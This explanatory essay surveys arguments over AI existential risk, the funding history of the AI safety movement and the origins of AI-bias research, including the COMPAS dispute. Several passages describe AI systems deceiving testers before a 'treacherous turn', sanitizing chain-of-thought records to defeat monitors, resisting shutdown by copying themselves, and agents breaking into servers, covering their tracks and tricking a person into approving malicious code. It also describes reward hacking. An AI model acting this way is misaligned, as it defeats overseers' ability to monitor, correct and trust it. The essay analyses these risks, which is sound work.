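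A reliable off switch is also hard to build. Burden et al. describe a result by Nate Soares of MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute) and his colleagues. The designers could assign a score to letting people press the button. If the score is too low, the machine will resist a shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine will try to provoke one. If the designers balance the scores so that the machine is indifferent, it has reason to gamble recklessly, because it can trigger a shutdown at no loss whenever a gamble goes badly.

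Testing the machine first may not solve the problem either. The electrode machine would know that its plan would alarm people, so it might conceal the plan until nobody could stop it, and then carry it out. Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". Until then, every test would seem to show that cleverer AI is safer AI, because a machine with bad goals has as much reason as one with good goals to behave well while people are watching. If the good machine passes a test 99 times out of 100 and the bad one 98 times, the testers learn almost nothing from a pass about which machine they have.

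Taken to its limit, this reply means that no amount of good behaviour could reassure us, and that we might already have built such a machine. But a machine would probably deceive people badly before it could deceive them well, and testers may catch it at that stage. They can also look at more than its behaviour. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?* (2026), companies now monitor a model's "chain of thought", the written reasoning it produces while working on a task. The same article reports OpenAI's admission that its new model, Astra, is better at sanitizing this record, so the method may not keep working.

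The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think a machine that took instructions too literally would fail long before anyone trusted it with a factory. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would take it out of service and redesign it. The objection applies well to a machine that makes such mistakes, but less well to one that knows what its makers want and hides that it is pursuing a different goal.

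### A decisive advantage

A hostile AI could cause human extinction only if people were unable to defeat it. Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might have no rival, and could then kill, persuade or block anyone who interfered with it. In 2008, Yudkowsky sketched a scenario in which an AI works out how to design proteins, orders them from a laboratory by courier, and uses them to build microscopic self-copying machines, all within about a week. He admitted that he had made this up, and that a cleverer mind would think of something better. AI programs have since become very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but the self-copying machines remain speculative. More recent scenarios involve a secret bioweapon, or an AI that tricks two nuclear powers into war.

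*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers, argues that extinction by AI is far-fetched. The researchers note that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and the mines that supply the metals, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep us alive. Before it could do without us, someone would have to automate the whole chain from mine to data centre. Each stage would take years, and people could intervene at every one.

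This is probably the best argument against extinction within a week, but it is weaker against a slower extinction. Companies have commercial reasons to automate mines, factories and power stations, and a checkpoint only helps if somebody is willing to stop there. A superintelligence with reason to keep people alive for now would also have reason to help with this automation, so that it no longer needed them.

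Richards and colleagues also deny that greater intelligence explains extinctions. Land plants, which had no intelligence, spread rapidly in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species by altering the atmosphere. But the example also supports the argument that AI could cause extinction. The plants had no wish to harm anything, and the paperclip machine destroys life in much the same way, as a side effect of its growth.

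### Carlsmith's estimate

Later writers dropped some of the more contentious assumptions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith relied less than earlier writers on a sudden intelligence explosion or a single machine that dominates the world. He avoided treating AI systems as maximisers of a fixed score, but kept the claim that many agents have reason to seek power. His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

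Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070. Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive to use anyway | 40% | 21% |
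| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause very great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
| Together, such systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5 per cent, but changing one premise can change it a good deal. If safe systems are very likely to be harder to build than unsafe ones, so that the 40 per cent in the third row becomes 80, the product doubles to about 10 per cent. If that figure is only 10, the product falls to 1.3 per cent. Smaller changes also add up. Someone who raises the first three figures by ten percentage points each, and the next two by five each, gets about 10 per cent without disagreeing sharply with Carlsmith on any premise.

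He revised the total to more than 10 per cent in a May 2022 note, without giving new figures for the separate premises.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost anything look unlikely. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each have only a 35 per cent chance of all happening, and an author who splits the story into more steps will get a lower number. Readers can also easily forget that each figure is conditional on the earlier steps. If some AI systems have already done a trillion dollars' worth of damage while seeking power, then alignment has proved difficult and the systems capable, so the next step is likelier than it looks today. Carlsmith added an appendix about such problems. His figure also covers only this one route to catastrophe, and leaves out others such as people using AI to make a plague.

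A more basic complaint is that the numbers have no foundation. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that a probability can come from past cases, as in insurance, or from a well-tested theory, as with the path of an asteroid. They think the probability of extinction by AI can't be estimated in either way, and that governments should not base policy on personal judgement. Carlsmith called his own estimate "highly-unstable" and said he mainly hoped to make the debate more productive. But he also thought that people who want to influence the future bet on it whether or not they write down a number.

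Carlsmith's separate premises are more useful than his overall estimate of 5 per cent, which is not a statistic like the rate of road deaths. The premises show where two people disagree, and some of them can be tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divided the argument further, into questions that researchers can investigate one at a time, such as whether an AI system knows that it is in training.

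### The case for near-certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares think estimates like Carlsmith's are far too low. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which launched a public campaign, argues that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die. The claim is conditional, not a prediction that anyone will build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a system's answers score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the system will pursue once it is much more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. Evolution gave them a taste for sweet food, which used to be a good guide to nourishment, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. In the same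 way, training might produce a machine that pleases people now but pursues something strange once it has more options.

People would then have only one try. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first failure of a machine that can kill everyone would leave no one to learn from it. Experience with weaker systems might not carry over, because those systems never had a chance of taking over. Those who make this argument do not claim to know how the machine would win, just as a beginner cannot predict the moves a chess program will use to beat him.

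The book assumes that somebody has built a superintelligence, so Carlsmith's figures for feasibility and incentives do not apply. His other four figures multiply to about 10 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to average nearly 99 per cent each. The comparison is rough, because Carlsmith's estimates also cover systems less powerful than a superintelligence, but it shows how little chance the book gives luck or precautions of preventing catastrophe.

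The comparison with evolution gives good reason to doubt that training will produce exactly the goals an AI's designers want, but it does not seem strong enough to make us nearly sure that those goals will be fatal. Engineers can look ahead, inspect their results and start again if they dislike them, none of which evolution could do. Carlsmith makes a similar point about chimpanzees, who did nothing deliberate to steer the evolution of humans, though he adds that control over the process may not be enough.

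### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger objection is to the idea of a superintelligence that escapes human control. They compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around them. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, since hospitals, courts and banks cannot adopt new methods as quickly as laboratories invent them.

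Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system may be extremely good at its work without having the passwords, money or legal authority to do much harm. Companies can audit it, restrict its access and monitor it with other programs, and people will have their own AI tools to help them do this. Narayanan and Kapoor favor making society resilient to accidents and attacks over keeping AI in a few hands.

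Supporters of the extinction argument can accept much of this and still worry. Hospitals' slow adoption of AI does not slow down an AI company that uses its own systems to do AI research. The distinction between capability and power also matters less if a capable system can take power that nobody gave it. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents in 2026 is a small-scale example. But Narayanan and Kapoor could say that it ended the way accidents with a normal technology usually do, with an investigation and better security.

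### What recent models can and cannot show

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on some of the argument's premises much more than on others. The Hindustan Times reports that AI models in laboratory studies have learned to seek power and tried to avoid shutdown, for example by attempting to copy themselves to another server. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took control of servers and tried to cover their tracks. In another case, agents from Anthropic escaped from a British government test and tried to trick a real person into approving malicious code.

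These cases suggest that AI systems don't always do what people tell them, and that instrumental goals are more than a philosophical idea. They also support Carlsmith's premise about incentives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and his company continues to build more capable models. But a model that resists shutdown in an experiment may be imitating stories about AI or trying to maximise a score, without having any lasting aim of its own.

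None of this shows whether such systems could defeat all of humanity, or whether the outcome would be permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are close to building AI that improves itself without human input. They may be right, but nobody has yet seen whether the gains would grow into an intelligence explosion or diminish. Recent experiments provide little evidence for or against the orthogonality thesis, which is about all possible minds, because they studied only a few actual ones.

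### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks the usual argument describes only one kind of existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she calls this kind "decisive" because a superintelligence causes the catastrophe fairly suddenly. In the other kind, "accumulative" risk, smaller harms weaken a society until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

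Suppose that fake videos have destroyed trust in the news, automated surveillance has crippled the political opposition, and many people have lost their jobs to AI. Then hackers use AI to shut down the electricity grid. A healthy society would repair the grid and punish the hackers, but people in this one cannot agree on what happened and are no longer willing to obey its institutions. This scenario does not require an AI that is smarter than humans or that seeks power.

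If she is right, some research on societal harms is also research on existential risk, and laws against surveillance or manipulation could help to prevent the worst outcomes. But societies have collapsed many times, and the survivors have usually rebuilt. To count as existential, a collapse would have to be global and permanent, and it is not obvious that harms such as unemployment and mistrust would lead to one. Nobody can calculate the probability of this kind of collapse either.

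### Why extinction might outweigh other harms

How bad extinction would be is a separate question from how likely it is. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill over 7.9 billion people, and the second would kill only another 80 million. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the second would also destroy the future that the first left possible. Survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old, might last for hundreds of millions of years more.

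Bostrom turned this into a calculation in his paper "Astronomical Waste" (2003). Many transhumanists wanted to speed technology up because delay postpones its benefits. But if the future could last a billion years, reducing the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of that future, and a delay of a few decades is tiny by comparison. For anyone who wants the greatest total of happy lives, safety therefore matters far more than speed. In his other 2003 paper, which contains the paperclip example, Bostrom nevertheless recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care. He hoped that it would protect people from other dangers, above all weapons based on nanotechnology.

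Richards and colleagues compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. If a loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes preventing it more important than anything else, and debate becomes pointless. Bostrom's numbers are enormous but finite, so his argument does not fail in quite this way. It can still make a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outweigh a current famine, and many people take this as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. Others reject the calculation from the start because they don't think that people who never come to exist have lost anything.

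None of this matters much to someone who, like Coxon, expects the danger soon. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. Even his original estimate of 5 per cent, spread over the 49 years from 2021, is a risk of about one in a thousand each year. That is roughly seven times the average person's risk of dying on the road, which most governments take seriously without any theory about the distant future. The comparison is inexact because disempowerment might not kill everyone, but it suggests that longtermism makes a difference mainly when the risk is tiny or centuries away.

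## Money, institutes and laboratories, 2010–2022

In 2010 the people who took the extinction argument seriously depended on a few rich donors. By the end of 2022 a foundation funded by a Facebook fortune was giving them tens of millions of dollars a year. Several of their friends and former colleagues were by then running companies that were trying to build the kind of AI they feared.

### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

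Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind, the earliest of these companies, in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at any intellectual task. That August, Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. According to Campos and Schiff's history of the cause and its donors, *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Yudkowsky introduced the two men to Peter Thiel, the institute's lead donor, and Thiel became DeepMind's first investor.

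Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had publicly said that his own earlier plans for such a machine would have led to catastrophe. His introduction makes more sense given that AGI seemed very distant to nearly everyone in 2010, and Legg was one of the few AI researchers who shared his worry. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, giving the project the backing of one of the world's richest companies.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

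Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, brought the argument to readers outside LessWrong. Bill Gates supplied a quotation for the back cover, and in October the entrepreneur Elon Musk said that with AI "we are summoning the demon". A few months before the book appeared, the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark had published an article on the same danger with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They wrote that AI's short-term effects depend on who controls it, while its long-term effects depend on whether it can be controlled at all.

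Most AI researchers were unimpressed. Some dismissed the book as philosophy. Andrew Ng, a leading machine learning researcher, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that until quite recently most academics wrote the subject off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to how one feels about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

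Russell was harder to dismiss because he had co-written the standard AI textbook. But neural networks were overtaking older methods at the time, and many neural network researchers associated him with the older methods.

### Puerto Rico, OpenAI and Berkeley

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and others had founded the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico that *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark. The accompanying open letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and did not mention extinction. The list of research priorities published with it included unemployment, privacy and the legal liability of self-driving cars as well as the control of superintelligent machines, so people who would never have signed a warning about human extinction could sign the letter.

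Musk gave the institute $10 million that year. In December he and Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, launched OpenAI with support from Thiel and other wealthy backers. The non-profit laboratory aimed to build AGI for everyone's benefit and share its work openly.

Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, which established alignment research at a leading university. The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017, at Asilomar in California. Several thousand AI researchers signed the resulting principles, and other groups then published more than a dozen sets of their own.

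According to Campos and Schiff, influence moved in 2015 and 2016 away from MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, and towards effective altruists with a different outlook. They name the research scientists Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano and the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky as its main figures. These men expected AI to improve gradually and thought its safety problems were solvable. If that is right, experiments on current systems can teach people how to handle future ones, and it makes sense to work inside the companies with the best systems. Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, after which lessons from weaker systems might be useless.

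### Five concrete problems

Amodei and Christiano put the new outlook into practice in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which they wrote with four colleagues from Google, OpenAI and Stanford. The paper is about accidents, meaning harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning philosophical concerns into a technical research agenda. Its five problems are easiest to understand with the paper's own example, a cleaning robot:

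- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** A robot that scores points whenever it sees no mess could cover its own cameras.
- **Scalable oversight.** The owner cannot inspect every job, so the robot has to work out from a few checks what she would approve of.
- **Safe exploration.** The robot should experiment with better ways of mopping, but it should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
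- **Robustness to distributional shift.** Habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor, where conditions differ from those in its training.

Some of these are small versions of Bostrom's disasters. The robot that covers its cameras satisfies its instructions in a way nobody wanted, as does the machine that puts electrodes in its sponsor's brain. But a graduate student can reproduce the robot's mistake in a simple simulation, try a remedy and measure whether it works, even if she thinks superintelligence is nonsense. The paper therefore brought in people whom *Superintelligence* had put off. The name "AI safety" also helped, because it sounded like ordinary engineering.

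None of the five problems covers Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a machine behaves well until nobody can stop it, and progress on the vase and mop problems might do little to prevent such a turn.

### Open Philanthropy's bet on OpenAI

Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. He was sceptical at first, and in 2012 he published a long critique of the Singularity Institute that advised against donating to it. By 2016 he had changed his mind about the cause, if not about the institute, and his foundation made the risks of advanced AI one of its main areas.

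Open Philanthropy made its most controversial grant in March 2017, when *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced $30 million over three years and a seat for Karnofsky on OpenAI's board. The foundation said it cared more about the partnership than about what the money would pay for. It wanted a close relationship with a leading AI lab, and considered only OpenAI and DeepMind to be clearly in that group. It thought such labs could give safety researchers access to the best systems, good careers and more respectability. It also thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that only studied the risks.

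OpenAI at first emphasised that AI should be spread widely, while its partner Open Philanthropy thought that some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents and misuse. Open Philanthropy noted with approval that OpenAI had since moved closer to this view.

Open Philanthropy had talked to other laboratories and safety organisations before deciding on the grant, but two of the technical advisers it relied on to judge AI research, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. Both also lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The foundation disclosed these ties at the end of the announcement.

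In October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the foundation recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI. This was an eighth of what OpenAI received. The *Timeline of AI safety* records a larger grant for policy work, $55 million over five years from 2019, to the new Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington. By 2023 the foundation's AI grants totaled $330 million, which by Campos and Schiff's account made it the field's main funder. The money paid for fellowships, conferences and training for young researchers, as well as the older institutes.

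People inside the movement criticized the OpenAI grant almost immediately. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all of the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the grant's main benefit to it was approval as a venture that people worried about AI could support. Others thought the money had helped OpenAI grow and so brought dangerous AI closer. Karnofsky himself has acknowledged that faster progress leaves less time to prepare.

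In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant says it is a misunderstanding to think that OpenAI might not have existed without it, and recalls that Altman offered the board seat as a friendly invitation, not as something for sale. The defender is probably right that OpenAI did not depend on the grant, since it was already more than a year old and had other backers. But this does not answer Hoffman's complaint about approval, which is strongest if OpenAI did not need the money. The defender also says that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety, but concedes that it is hard to show what any one board member changed.

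### Tallinn, cryptocurrency and FTX

The other donors were fewer, and their wealth was less stable. Tallinn, the Skype programmer, gave mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The *Timeline of AI safety* puts his giving in 2021 at $15–20 million, a large increase due mainly to a pledge he had made the year before and a jump in the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. MIRI had benefited from a similar boom in 2017, when people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency donated to it.

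In 2022 the cause gained a donor who looked set to give more than any other. Sam Bankman-Fried, a committed effective altruist who had made his fortune in his twenties, owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That year his FTX Future Fund began making grants to projects meant to improve the long-term future, including many on AI. Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX and its sister firm, Alameda Research, also led a $580 million investment round in Anthropic, which was far larger than Open Philanthropy's total giving to the field.

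FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse also ended the Future Fund. People who had hired staff or quit jobs relying on its promises were unsure whether they would be paid. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself.

Cowen's joke is a little unfair, since professional investors missed the fraud too. But well before the collapse, critics within effective altruism had asked for whistle-blower protection and less dependence on technology billionaires. The field lost a large share of its expected income in a week and became more dependent on Open Philanthropy than before. With dozens of medium-sized donors, it would have carried on after losing one.

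### An outside portrait of the community

The best-known outside study of these people also began with the Future Fund. In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and her co-authors Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang looked at whom the fund supported and asked what held the group together. In their 2024 paper on the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, published in the journal *First Monday*, they argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge.

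*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, in which researchers observe how a group lives and works. Ahmed and her colleagues looked at four places where the community makes and spreads its ideas.

80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises effective altruists on careers, compares problems by how important, solvable and neglected they are. Preventing human extinction scores highly on importance almost by definition, and very few people used to work on it, so the organisation advises students that AI safety is among the best things they could do with their lives. On the movement's web forums, people build on each other's posts within days, so a claim can become widely accepted there before any outsider has examined it.

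AI forecasting expresses the belief as a number. Users of forecasting websites predict when AGI will arrive, for example, and the sites combine their answers into a single date. Each answer may be little more than a hunch, but the median of a thousand looks like a measurement, and a journalist or an official can quote it.

Research papers similarly divide the belief that AI could escape control into technical questions, as *Concrete Problems* did. A reader can then judge whether an experiment worked without asking whether the catastrophe that motivated it is likely.

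In prize competitions, a funder chooses the question and the judges, and pays newcomers to think about the question. Such a competition can still invite criticism of the funder's own beliefs. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million to anyone who could substantially change its estimates of the danger from AI, though winning still depended on the fund's idea of a good argument. The fund collapsed within two months.

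Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that such practices combine moral conviction with claims to knowledge, and that members who work in technology companies, universities and policy organisations bring this combination into public debate. The researchers have their own point of view. Ahmed had worked at the AI Now Institute, a centre of the societal-harms strand, and the paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power, whose editors regard shaping the discussion of the AI industry as "itself a form of power" (quoted in Hendrix 2024, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). They also did not study the AI-ethics community, so their findings cannot show whether that community, which has its own conferences, funders and favourite books, produces knowledge very differently.

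The community said little in direct response. When somebody shared the abstract on LessWrong, one reader complained that he had trouble finding the main point. But members have answered the general charge of insularity, and Transformer reports their reasons. Peer review is slow, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says that three months in this field are like three years elsewhere. Reviewers in computer science are unpaid and overworked, and some now pass the job to ChatGPT. Established academics also ignored the subject for years, so the people who cared about it had to build their own channels. Members also point out that friends and couples work together in every science.

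Campos and Schiff give another reason to doubt that the group's members all think alike. They disagree sharply about how hard alignment is, whether to halt AI development, and whether OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. The way a belief spreads also does not show that it is false, since nearly every scientific field recruits students and rewards those who work on its questions.

These replies explain why the community works as it does, but it still lacks outside criticism. Krueger, a member of the community, asked colleagues why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. One common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is very close to what Ahmed describes. *Transformer* is also critical, although its main funder is Coefficient Giving. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* largely accepts the diagnosis and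 proposes rules requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and let others verify their claims.

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) instead criticizes the study's statement that AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events". That description fits most of the people Ahmed observed, but it leaves out engineers who use "AI safety" to mean making ordinary systems reliable.

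### Building what they feared

Some people who feared AGI helped to build it. Altman gave his reasons in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public years later in a lawsuit between them. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing advanced AI, and if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted somebody other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to do it first.

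The argument appealed to effective altruists, who are used to asking what would have happened without them. By this reasoning, if AGI is coming regardless, careful people who stay away do not delay it and leave the work to others who are less careful. Researchers also had a practical reason to join AI companies, since testing ideas on the most advanced systems increasingly required working for the companies that owned them. 80,000 Hours listed jobs at OpenAI, and later at Anthropic, among the ways to reduce the danger.

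In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In 2020 it released GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors. Amodei, by then head of research, had helped to create it. Around the end of that year he left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic, which they intended to be more careful than OpenAI. Tallinn led its first funding round.

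Campos and Schiff describe a split in the movement over such companies. One side thinks the companies take the danger much more seriously than a competitor such as Meta does. The other holds them mainly responsible for speeding up AI and doubts that their safety research makes up for it. Transformer is harsher, describing the claim that good people must build AGI before bad people do as a way for companies to turn the risk to their own advantage.

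The quarrel depends on whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the added competition raises it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a careless company that builds AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 10 per cent chance. If a careful company joins a careless one and is equally likely to finish first, the risk falls from 20 per cent to 15. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and this adds eight percentage points to each figure, the risk is 23 per cent, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out. Nobody knows the real figures, and a company's founders have obvious reasons to assume that competition will add little risk.

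The argument can also be reused. Altman made it about Google, and six years later Anthropic's founders had much the same reason to compete with OpenAI. Each new company gives the others another rival to worry about, which makes it truer that AGI is coming regardless.

Christiano, who had also led safety work at OpenAI, left at about the same time as Amodei but founded a non-profit rather than a competitor. His Alignment Research Center studies how to make AI systems safe, and later began testing companies' models.

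## Where research on AI's societal harms came from, 1976–2020

While the movement to prevent extinction from AI was gaining donors and laboratories, other researchers were studying software that courts, police forces and employers already used. They came from computer science, law, journalism and the social study of technology, and few had ties to Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's circles. Some of their questions go back to Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose own program alarmed him.

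### Weizenbaum's second thoughts

Weizenbaum had escaped Nazi Germany as a boy. He designed the first computerised banking system before he came to MIT, as ben-Aaron (1985) notes in *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*. In the mid-1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. With a script called DOCTOR, it imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. If someone mentioned her mother, it could ask about her family without understanding either word.

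Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) recounts that some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked for privacy so that they could confide in his program, ELIZA. Therapists suggested automating therapy, according to *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture on his work. Others thought he had solved the problem of getting computers to understand language. Angus's *Wisdom and Machines* (1979) explains that Weizenbaum thought no general solution was possible because the meaning of everyday talk depends so much on its context.

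Today's chatbots make that last claim look doubtful, but the main argument of his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, doesn't depend on it. According to Just Tech's summary, Weizenbaum accepted that AI might be possible but argued that people should never let computers make important decisions. He distinguished deciding, which a computer can do by calculating which option scores best, from choosing, which takes judgement, including things that nobody can calculate, such as compassion. For instance, a program might accurately predict which prisoners will offend again, but somebody would still have to choose whether to keep a man in prison for what he might do.

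He also criticised people who reasoned as if they were computers. One of his examples, retold in the University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason*, concerns scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed laying landmines over wide areas as a technical alternative.

The book made Weizenbaum "a heretic" at MIT, according to Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza*, which also places his alarm beside Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. But Hawking worried about machines escaping human control, while Weizenbaum worried about what people would willingly hand over to them. *The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanical view of human beings.

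### Three kinds of bias

Twenty years later Batya Friedman, who studied how people use computers, and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum asked what makes a program unfair. According to AcaWiki's summary of their 1996 paper, *Bias in Computer Systems*, they examined 17 systems from different fields and called a system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some people in favour of others. The definition requires both. A cash machine that refuses one customer because of a loose wire is unfair to her, but it isn't biased because the error is not systematic. Nor is a bathroom scale that adds a kilogram to everybody's weight, since its systematic error treats nobody unfairly.

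Friedman and Nissenbaum distinguished three sources of bias:

- **Preexisting bias** comes from institutions, customs and attitudes outside the computer. A hiring program that learns from prejudiced managers has this kind.
- **Technical bias** comes from the design or its limits. If a program lists job applicants alphabetically, ten to a screen, a busy manager will look at more people called Adams than people called Young.
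- **Emergent bias** appears only when people use the system. An online form that suits fluent readers becomes unfair if an agency starts to require it of people who can barely read.

Engineers can often remove technical bias on their own. Preexisting bias is harder to remove, because the program may be accurately copying the world. Friedman and Nissenbaum still wanted people to judge software by its freedom from bias, as well as by its reliability, accuracy and efficiency. A collection that Friedman edited for CSLI Publications opens with their paper, followed by one by Nissenbaum on accountability, so it already covered two of the concerns in FAccT's name, fairness and accountability.

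All this came before Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. But neither Weizenbaum's book nor the 1996 paper started a field at once, and later researchers partly chose their predecessors in retrospect, as those concerned with extinction did with Turing and Wiener. The field took shape in the 2010s, when programs that learned from data had spread widely enough for outsiders to find their mistakes.

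### The COMPAS dispute

One of the most famous cases involved COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to offend again. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica examined it in *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, derived the scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. The company kept the exact calculation secret.

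The reporters therefore checked the results instead of the formula. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they used a public-records request to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, Florida. Judges there used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters then searched court and jail records for new arrests. Their main comparison used 7,214 defendants they could follow for two years and counted scores of 5 or more out of 10 as "higher risk".

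Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as higher risk (the false-positive rates). Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants as low risk. The program's mistakes therefore tended to hurt Black defendants and help white ones.

Northpointe replied that the program was fair because a given rating meant about the same thing for both races. Of the defendants the program rated higher risk, 63 per cent of the Black ones and 59 per cent of the white ones were arrested again within two years. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy a judge, who wants to know how far to trust a rating, but that a defendant who was never going to reoffend would want to know his chance of being rated higher risk anyway.

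Both standards seem reasonable, but a program usually can't meet both. To see why, suppose that a program rates 100 people from each of two groups, and that reoffending is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| People the program labels high risk | 40 | 20 |
| Those with the label who reoffend | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
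| Reoffenders the program misses | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Others whom it wrongly labels high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 5 of 75 (7%) |

The label is right three times out of four in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to get the label as such a person in group B. The program could raise group B's false-positive rate to match group A's 20 per cent by labelling ten more people who will not reoffend, but then only 15 of the 30 people labelled in group B would reoffend, compared with three in four in group A. It could instead label fewer people in group A, but then it would miss a larger share of that group's reoffenders.

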